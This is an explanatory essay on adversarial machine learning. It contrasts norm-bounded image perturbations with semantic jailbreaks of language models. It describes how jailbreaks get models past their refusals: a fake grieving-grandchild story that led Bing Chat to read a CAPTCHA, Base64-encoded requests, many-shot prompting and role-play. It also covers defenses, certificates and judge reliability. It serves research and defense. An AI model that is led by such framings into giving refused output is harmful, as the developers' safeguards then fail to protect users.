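# Imperceptible Image Perturbations and Semantic Jailbreaks: Why They Are Different Threat Models

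## What the two kinds of attack are

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers study both as adversarial machine learning, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), covers both in a single catalog of attacks.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to it before passing it to GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognizes objects. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs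 and Text*, 2019).

The jailbreak dates from around the start of October 2023, when a user named Denis Shiryaev showed Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The chatbot declined to read it and explained what CAPTCHAs are for. Shiryaev then pasted the same puzzle onto a picture of a locket, wrote that the locket had belonged to his grandmother, who had just died, and asked for help with the private code inside. According to Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023), the chatbot offered condolences and read out the letters. Nothing in the picture or the message was hidden, and a kind person who read the story might well have helped.

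Security researchers compare attacks like these using a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows, and may change, and what counts as success. A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies the attacker. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including how its developers built and trained it, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it lets testers examine how a system would hold up in the worst case. It also allows for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense in place.

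### Small changes to an image

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and returns a score for each label it has learned. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A training algorithm measures the network's error on each example as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

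An attacker can use the same method with the weights held fixed, computing how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. This shows which pixel values to raise and which to lower to make the network as wrong as possible.

The changes must be limited, because an attacker who could change anything could replace the panda with a gibbon, and the network would be right to call it a gibbon. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a rule that gives the size of a change as one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give 8/255 as a typical figure. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255,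 so under the ℓ∞ norm this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter using a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let there be *n* inputs, and let the weights have an average size of *m*. If the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*. The budget limits ε but not *n*, which is large for images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the total. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same attack to work.

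The panda attack took a single step. It computed the gradient once, kept only the sign for each pixel value, and moved every value up or down by the maximum allowed, ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that would work. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. At each step, it moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then recomputes the gradient because the best direction may have changed. If a value moves more than ε from its original value, the attack brings it back to that limit. The loss usually stops rising after tens of steps.

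This procedure could get stuck and miss a much worse perturbation elsewhere inside the budget. To test this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The researchers acknowledged that this does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation, but the result suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. For images, then, a tester has an automatic attack that comes close to the worst case.

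That attacker also makes a defense possible. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct responses. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss, and *S* the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low under that attack. In practice the two alternate, and each round uses new attacks on the current version of the network.

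Adversarial training helps a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that read handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. The network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing (86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the noise), so the benefit came from training on worst-case changes rather than on noise in general.

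But adversarial training has not fully solved even the narrow problem it was designed for. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Later networks did better, but Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that the best ones cost about as much to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, and judged that they still lagged behind people. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. In 2026 Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved and called it a "toy" problem.

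### Talking a language model out of a refusal

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model many abilities, including some its developers don't want it to use. In safety training, which follows, developers typically train the model on examples of good responses, then have people compare pairs of its answers and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

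Refusal does not remove the underlying ability. Bing Chat could already read the distorted letters before the locket story led it to do so. This is why *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks, which draw out abilities that a model has, from attacks that cause it to make errors. The paper considers an attacker who is an ordinary chat user and cannot see the model's weights or training data, but can try again after a failure.

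Of the many types of jailbreak, three cover most of what follows. The first is role-play and persuasion. The attacker puts the request inside a story, or gives a false reason for it, so that granting it seems harmless or even kind. The locket is an example. *JailBound* (2026), which sorts jailbreaks by how they work, lists fictional, educational, role-play and administrative settings among the usual disguises. Wei and colleagues suggested that many jailbreaks succeed by making a model's goals conflict. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and a well-chosen prompt makes it hard to do all three at once.

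Obfuscation attacks instead hide the request in a code, a rare language or an odd format that the model can still understand. One mild test question from Wei and colleagues asked what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused the question in plain English but answered when it was encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The researchers argued that pretraining had covered far more kinds of text than safety training had, so the model understood the encoded question without recognizing it as one to refuse. Few people could read such a string at sight, so it could not persuade them.

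Many-shot prompting fills the prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant complies, and puts the real request at the end. It became practical when models began to accept very long inputs. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes tests with up to 256 invented dialogues. With only a handful, Claude 2.0 would likely still refuse, but it became steadily more likely to give a harmful answer as the number grew. Anthropic found the same statistical pattern when models learned harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, which suggests that the attack exploits an ordinary and useful ability. For example, if a prompt contains a hundred questions, each followed by an answer in rhyme, the model will probably rhyme its answer to the next question without being asked.

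Role-play, persuasion and many-shot prompting are all semantic jailbreaks because they work through the meaning of text that anyone can read. Obfuscation is not a semantic jailbreak, though the boundaries blur in practice because attackers often combine several methods in one prompt. *SoK* (2026) instead sorts jailbreaks by how attackers produce their prompts, for instance by using signals from inside the model, by having another language model write the prompts, or by steering a conversation over several turns. A computer search can also find jailbreaks that read as gibberish. These are the most similar to the panda attack, as the search can use gradients, but a string of gibberish at the end of a question is easy to see.

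How often jailbreaks work depends heavily on the type of jailbreak and on the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small language models with 50 prompts of each type, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least partly harmful. Direct requests, which use no trick, succeeded 7.7% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% for role-play, 53.4% for hypothetical framing and 62.3% for obfuscation. Role-play worked 62% of the time on one model, Mistral-7B, but no more than 14% of the time on any of the other six. Most of the successes were partial, and only 2.6% of answers across all the prompts counted as fully harmful. Because the models were small, these figures are a poor guide to the large commercial chatbots, which have further protections around them.

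### Why vision researchers looked to the brain

Some researchers have tried to defend networks by copying the brain, because perturbations that ruin a network's answer seem to leave human viewers unaffected. Experiments have since tested that assumption. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, concluded that the networks must be "missing a fundamental ingredient that is implemented in the brain". They suggested that the ingredient might be the way neurons combine their inputs. Artificial networks may fail because they add up thousands of tiny changes, but the branches through which a biological neuron receives signals act more like switches, and only some ten to a hundred inputs can simply be added together. So they trained artificial networks to behave more like switches. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired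 Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, also started from the premise that human vision is "virtually unaffected", and borrowed other features of biological vision, including its randomness.

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed thousands of photographs to mice, recorded the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained a network so that pictures that produced similar responses in the mouse brain would also produce similar responses in the network. They reasoned roughly that because an adversarial image and its original look the same to a viewer by definition, the brain probably responds to them similarly. A network whose internal activity resembles the brain's should therefore be less likely to treat them differently.

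This whole argument depends on its first step, that the attack makes no difference to the person. That step doesn't hold for the locket, because a bare CAPTCHA and a plea from a grieving grandchild look different to a human reader, and the plea is meant to change the reader's mind. It is unclear whether the reasoning that led from human eyesight to brain-inspired defenses still applies when the attack is an argument that people can read and might believe.

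## How each attack is defined: goal, limits and measure of success

The assumption that a person notices no difference is part of the definition of an image attack. The attacker starts with an image *x* whose correct label is *y* and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where *f* is the network, *L* the loss and δ the perturbation. This is the inner half of the training goal that Mądry and colleagues wrote down. The label *y* belongs to the original image, and the formula keeps it for every altered version. Nobody checks whether *x* + δ still shows a panda, because the limit on δ should guarantee that it does.

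The usual definition of a jailbreak contains no such limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define success through a judge. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's task is to

$$\text{find } p \in T^{*} \text{ such that } J\big(M(p),\,q\big)=1$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and *T*\* is the set of all token sequences. *M* is the language model, and *q* is a request that it should refuse. The judge *J* takes the response and the request, and returns 1 if the response is unsafe. The attacker usually reworks *q*, but the final prompt *p* can be any text.

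### Why only one of them has a natural bound

Rando and colleagues trace this difference to what each system should do. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, so swapping the panda for a gibbon doesn't count as an attack. A definition therefore has to distinguish a classification error from a correct response to a changed picture. Ideally it would require the altered image to keep its true label, but no formula can check that directly, so researchers require the altered image to stay close to the original, using the norm as a proxy for looking alike.

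A language model breaks its safety rule if it produces a forbidden output, such as working instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt was. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, so any limit on the prompt's distance from a reference text would be arbitrary.

Without a bound, jailbreaks are harder to compare and test. A tester can directly compare two image attacks that both stay within 8/255, but there is no common scale for comparing a short string of gibberish with a long conversation. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that testers also lose a check on their own work. An image attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is probably faulty. Automated jailbreaks have an unlimited budget and still often fail, which may mean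 that the model is robust or that the search is weak. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do.

Some jailbreak research also lets the attacker retrain the language model, not just write prompts, because an attacker who trains the model to comply still gets the harmful text. An image attacker who can retrain the network is of little interest, since they could simply train it to be wrong.

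Whether an output is acceptable can depend on the prompt, so the rule isn't quite as independent of the input as this argument suggests. Rando and colleagues mention a user who types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no interesting weakness. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, in which "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due but terrible advice on how often to shower. This dependence doesn't justify restoring the bound, because it gives no reason to favor prompts that resemble some other prompt.

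### What the human judge decides

Both definitions depend on a human judgment. For an image perturbation, a person must still see the same thing in the image. Testers use a limit on the perturbation's norm in place of that judgment, so they only have to compare labels, and any two of them will count the same number of successes. A jailbreak must produce output that a person would judge unacceptable, and there is no simple measurement to replace that judgment.

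Early testers searched the responses for set phrases. Most now use another language model or a classifier trained to judge responses, and the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labelers on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models wrongly flagged fewer responses in most cases, but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. By these figures, for a set containing 100 harmful responses, testers would count about 117 successful attacks with the classifier and about 7 with the least sensitive chat model.

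*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Its researchers attacked four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 22% of them harmful. On a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance. The filtering made these cases hard to judge. In a test without that filter, Boreiko and colleagues found that one of the four judges agreed with people on 92% of 2,000 responses.

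The two results are compatible because plain refusals are easy to recognize, so a judge can be right about nearly all of them and still be unreliable about the responses it flags. The attack success rate is a count of those flagged responses. The problem is worst for attacks that try many times. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts at a request will produce about ten false successes, and testers usually need only one to count a request as broken. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

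Human labels aren't definitive either, because labelers can follow different rules. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Boreiko and colleagues required a response to be both harmful and relevant to the request. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

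A perfect judge would come close to solving the whole problem, because a developer could run it on every response and block the bad ones. Boreiko and colleagues say it would solve the problem completely, but a tester knows the undisguised request *q* and can give it to the judge, while a filter in a real product has access only to the disguised prompt.

### What a certificate covers for an image

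Testing can show that known attacks fail. A certificate is a proof that every attack within a stated limit will fail, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The limit makes such a proof possible.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier and make many copies of the input, adding random noise to each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

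$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the final answer. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

The proof works because a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most votes must stay the same. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues showed that a shift of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the winner's share to no less than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − ‖δ‖/σ). The radius *R* is the shift length at which this lower bound falls to one half.

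Take σ = 0.25, a winning label with probability 0.9, and a runner-up with at most 0.1. The bell-curve positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.32$$

Now compare this with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the attacker moves all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image by that much, the ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 12.2$$

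A length of 12.2 is about 38 times the certified radius. Even the panda's faint pattern, at about one step per value, would have a length of about 1.5 in an image of this size. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers about a fifth of one step per value. More noise would raise the radius, but to reach 12.2 with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 9.5, nearly ten times the full range from black to white, which would make any picture unrecognizable.

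A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their formula can't be improved if the two probabilities are all we know about the classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their 2019 classifiers were certifiably correct on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3. Even for images, then, this kind of proof covers only a small part of the standard threat model, though anyone can calculate which part.

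### What a certificate covers for a text

Certificates for language models count changed characters or tokens, because text has no pixel values. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of the simplest, called erase-and-check. It protects against an attacker who adds tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum *d*, and passes each shortened prompt to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. When the attacker has added no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the system also rejects the attacked prompt.

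Kumar and colleagues could therefore find the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, by measuring how many plain harmful requests the filter caught. The rate was 92% with Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as the filter. With up to 20 tokens erased, the system also let through 97% of safe prompts. The method needs far more computation if the attacker may scatter the extra tokens throughout the prompt, because there are more than 10<sup>22</sup> ways to choose 20 tokens to erase from a 120-token prompt.

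The certificate applies only if the harmful request remains in the prompt word for word. If an attacker turns the request into a story, no amount of erasing will recover the original sentence. The filter may still recognize the story as harmful, but there is no proof that it will. Kumar and colleagues note that, unlike in vision, someone trying to get past a model's safeguards doesn't need to make the changes imperceptible.

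SmoothLLM, a defense closer to Cohen's method, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes the majority result. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate, which assumes that an attack stops working once some number *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice. The success of both gradient-based and semantic attacks declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero, so the paper offers a weaker guarantee that holds with a certain probability. Both guarantees depend on an assumption about how fragile the attack is. Gibberish that a computer has tuned character by character may well be fragile, but the story of the grandmother's locket would still work with a few typing errors.

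A more recent attempt shows how hard it is to certify even small edits. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly hide a random part of the user's tokens from the model and take a vote over the results. They report that their method certifies changes to about 15 tokens on average when the model sees 70% of the user's text. However, the condition in their theorem doesn't match the one they derive in the proof, which requires the winner's lead in the vote to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a random selection misses every changed token. With one changed token and 70% of the text visible, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but a lead can't be larger than 1. Under the proof's condition, this setting therefore certifies no changes, and certifying even one would require showing the model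 less than half of the user's text.

Better mathematics might enlarge these radii, but it wouldn't make them useful against rewritten prompts, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether two requests ask for the same thing. Rewriting a 50-word request may change all 50 words. A certificate that large would also cover every other 50-word text, most of them harmless, and a model that gave the same answer to all of them would refuse nearly everything. Small edits can also change the meaning, since "how to pick a lock" is one word away from "how to pick a hat".

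### Attempts to restore a bound

Boreiko and colleagues looked for a limit that would suit text better. They chose fluency, on the grounds that many successful attacks contain strings that no person would write. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens, then used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. For a window of eight tokens, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>8</sub>, the perplexity is

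$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A high perplexity means that the text contains many unusual pairs of adjacent tokens. The attacker may use only prompts with a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text meets. At that value, each token has on average about a 1 in 38,000 chance of following the one before.

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The strongest attack was an automated search for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. The filter stopped the original version almost completely, but after the researchers adapted the search to use only strings that would pass the filter, its average success rate was 82%, compared with 89% without the filter. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose succeeded 13% of the time, with or without the filter.

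A stricter threshold, which rejected 5% of natural text, limited the strongest attack's success rate to about 25% on one model, Llama 2 7B. The lenient threshold, which was meant to let all normal text through, rejected only 0.3% of the harmful requests in the original English, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones.

This limit lets Boreiko and colleagues compare attacks on equal terms, which was their main aim, but it doesn't do what ε does for images. ε keeps the attacker near a particular picture, which supposedly keeps the correct answer fixed. The fluency limit only keeps the attacker within ordinary writing, which leaves plenty of room for role-play, false justifications and every other semantic jailbreak.

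Schwinn and colleagues would prefer a simpler goal. They argue that current tests confuse whether a model was trained to follow the right rules with whether it keeps to those rules under attack. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so those models can fail the test without any attack.

They propose studying narrower tasks with clear answers. A tester could check whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. Or developers could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. The tester would then know that a successful input exists, and could recognize success without a judge. These tasks make the output measurable again while still letting the attacker send any text.

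Schwinn and colleagues also give the main objection to their own proposal, which is that researchers may get good at the simple task and miss the real danger. People have broken leading models with simple rewordings of requests, revealing weaknesses that automated attacks had not. Similarly, in vision, defenses that held up against norm-bounded attacks could fail when someone just changed an image's colors.

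### Was the bound ever the right comparison?

That last example suggests a reply to Rando and colleagues, which they discuss themselves. Vision researchers always knew that the norm was a simplification. A real-world attacker can put a sticker on an object or photograph it from a strange angle, and has no reason to stay within a budget of 8/255. Resistance to small perturbations was necessary for security but never sufficient. Researchers could set equally artificial limits on jailbreaks, such as a fixed number of added words, but they have mostly chosen to face the unlimited problem. On this view, the two fields differ partly because of what researchers decided to study.

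This is fair, but it doesn't make the two limits equivalent. A small norm is at least a plausible reason to think the correct label hasn't changed. A limit of 20 added words is convenient for testers but has no such connection to what the model should do.

The other reply is that if a harmful output is wrong whatever the input, a defender can ignore the input and block the output everywhere. This defense doesn't work for an image classifier, which should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, so the label alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong. A language model's response contains much more information, and Schwinn and colleagues agree that this gives defenders an opportunity they never had in vision.

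Emde and colleagues have turned this idea into a certificate that holds for every possible prompt. Their system is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. A large language model generates an answer. A second, much smaller model, trained only on text from the permitted subject, estimates how probable the answer is without seeing the prompt, so an attacker can't change that estimate. The system rejects the answer if the large model assigns it a far higher probability than the small one does. If the small model gives an answer a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, and the system tolerates a ratio of up to 10<sup>8</sup>, then no prompt can make the system produce that answer with a probability above 10<sup>−12</sup> per attempt.

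In tests on three subjects, the system guaranteed a probability below 10<sup>−10</sup> for 95% of the off-topic texts, at a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of the on-topic ones. Stronger guarantees lowered the score on a medical benchmark. The large model alone scored 73.4%, compared with 66.7% under a guaranteed limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> on the probability of each off-topic text in the test set, and 47.7% under a limit of 10<sup>−10</sup>.

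The guarantee applies to one exact wording at a time. A dangerous idea can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and Emde and colleagues say that adding up the probabilities of all of them is not feasible. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around any defense that blocks outputs by splitting a harmful request into questions whose answers are harmless one by one. The small model also captures meaning poorly and may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. This weakness matters less for a medical chatbot that only needs to stay away from unrelated subjects such as tax fraud. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject to stay within, and the answers it should refuse often use the same vocabulary as answers it should give.

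## Do imperceptible perturbations affect people? Vision experiments

The brain-inspired defenses are based on the premise that people can't see the perturbation and that it doesn't influence what they see in the picture. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a perturbation too faint to notice may still change a close decision. Researchers have tested both claims, and the results depend on the perturbation budget and on which network produced the perturbation.

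### Can people see the change?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot perturbed photographs of birds. Participants first saw examples of clean, slightly perturbed and heavily perturbed images. They then judged 50 images: ten original photographs and four perturbed copies of each, with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255. They noticed it more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

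These participants knew what to look for and saw several versions of the same photograph, so they probably detected perturbations better than a casual viewer would. Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, so anyone who answered "perturbed" every time would have scored well, but the misses at 1/255 show that most people weren't doing that.

There is less evidence for perturbations measured by ℓ2 length. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports pilot data in which a length of 5 was below the point where people notice noise. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image, changes each value by about 3 steps, which roughly agrees with the bird survey.

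So the usual budget of 8/255 is not imperceptible to an attentive viewer. But an undefended network fails at much smaller budgets. In tests by Redgrave and Czajka, one such network named the right bird species in 73.7% of clean photographs and in 0.15% of those attacked at 1/255. Changes that people can't see are therefore still enough to make a network give wrong answers.

### A small push in the attack's direction

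Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so experimenters build a perturbation using neural networks and test whether it also works on people. They try this because perturbations built for one network often work on another.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed their experiment to make this transfer as likely as possible. They optimized each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a filter to the networks' input that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. They chose a perturbation budget of 32/255, large enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

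A visible pattern might cause errors simply by spoiling the picture. To control for this, the researchers also tested the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the amount of change the same. The flipped version altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the unflipped version than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analyzed the same experiment and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

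In another condition, both available labels were wrong. A participant might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of animals or vegetables, so the perturbation did more than hide the object. The bias was reliable only when people answered quickly.

When people had unlimited time to look, the perturbations generally didn't fool them. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the visual cortex's many feedback connections, which need time to act, may protect people, in which case engineers could try to copy them. The other is that people may remain just as vulnerable, and have only seemed robust because attackers can't find the right perturbations using networks without feedback.

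Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelet, with one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and participants would choose the omelet that looked more like a cat.

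The omelet itself doesn't help answer this question, so a person unaffected by the perturbation would choose the attack's target at the chance rate of 50%. At 2/255, people chose the target on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

To see how small the effect on people is, suppose that the perturbation determines the viewer's answer on some trials and the viewer guesses on the rest, matching the target half the time. A score of 52% then means that the perturbation determined the answer on 4% of trials, and a score of 85.3% means that it did so on about 71%. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose the target on roughly 55% to 57% of trials.

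The effect is small, but people weren't just choosing the cleaner picture, because the same pair of pictures drew different answers when the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like". The bias also appeared for every pair of target objects in the experiment. But the design magnifies a weak influence, because the real content of the pictures doesn't help people answer the question. The perturbation can sway a close choice like this, but when people had to classify a single perturbed image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

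Perturbations from convolutional networks, whose layout partly follows the visual cortex, biased people's choices. Perturbations from self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image in a way the visual cortex does not, also biased them, and people found these more convincing when they compared the two kinds directly. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and that this similarity doesn't come mainly from brain-like wiring.

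### Stronger effects from robust networks

Those perturbations came mostly from ordinary networks, which an attacker can fool with patterns that mean nothing to a person. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many of these patterns, so an attack has to use features that matter more to people, such as an added outline or texture. McNeal and Ratan Murty likewise found that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks were more meaningful and worked better across different models.

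Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested such perturbations on people. Their 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and assigned it to one of nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong animal, participants chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

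A budget of 30 is about two and a half times the ℓ2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation. Spread evenly, it would change each value by about 20 steps out of 255. It is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of length 30 also doesn't change people's answers, which is why Gaziv and colleagues treated the range up to 30 as one where researchers had presumed people to be stable. The experiment shows that people are much less stable than random noise had suggested, but at a perturbation size well above the usual attack budget.

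It also doesn't show that robust networks classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices on about half of the pictures on which it disagreed with another network. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched only one of the two networks, but the experiment also found that none of the four matched people clearly better than the others.

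Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore brings networks closer to human vision but does not make them match it, so an attack on such a network only roughly predicts what would fool a person.

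### When the attack changes the picture

If an attack alters a picture of a dog and most viewers then see a cat, it is unclear whether the attack has fooled them or turned the picture into one of a cat. The standard definition of an image attack keeps the original label, so a network that answers "cat" would be marked wrong even though most viewers agree with it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens. They trained an unusually robust network for CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automatic attacks. The network still classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to label the other 2,629.

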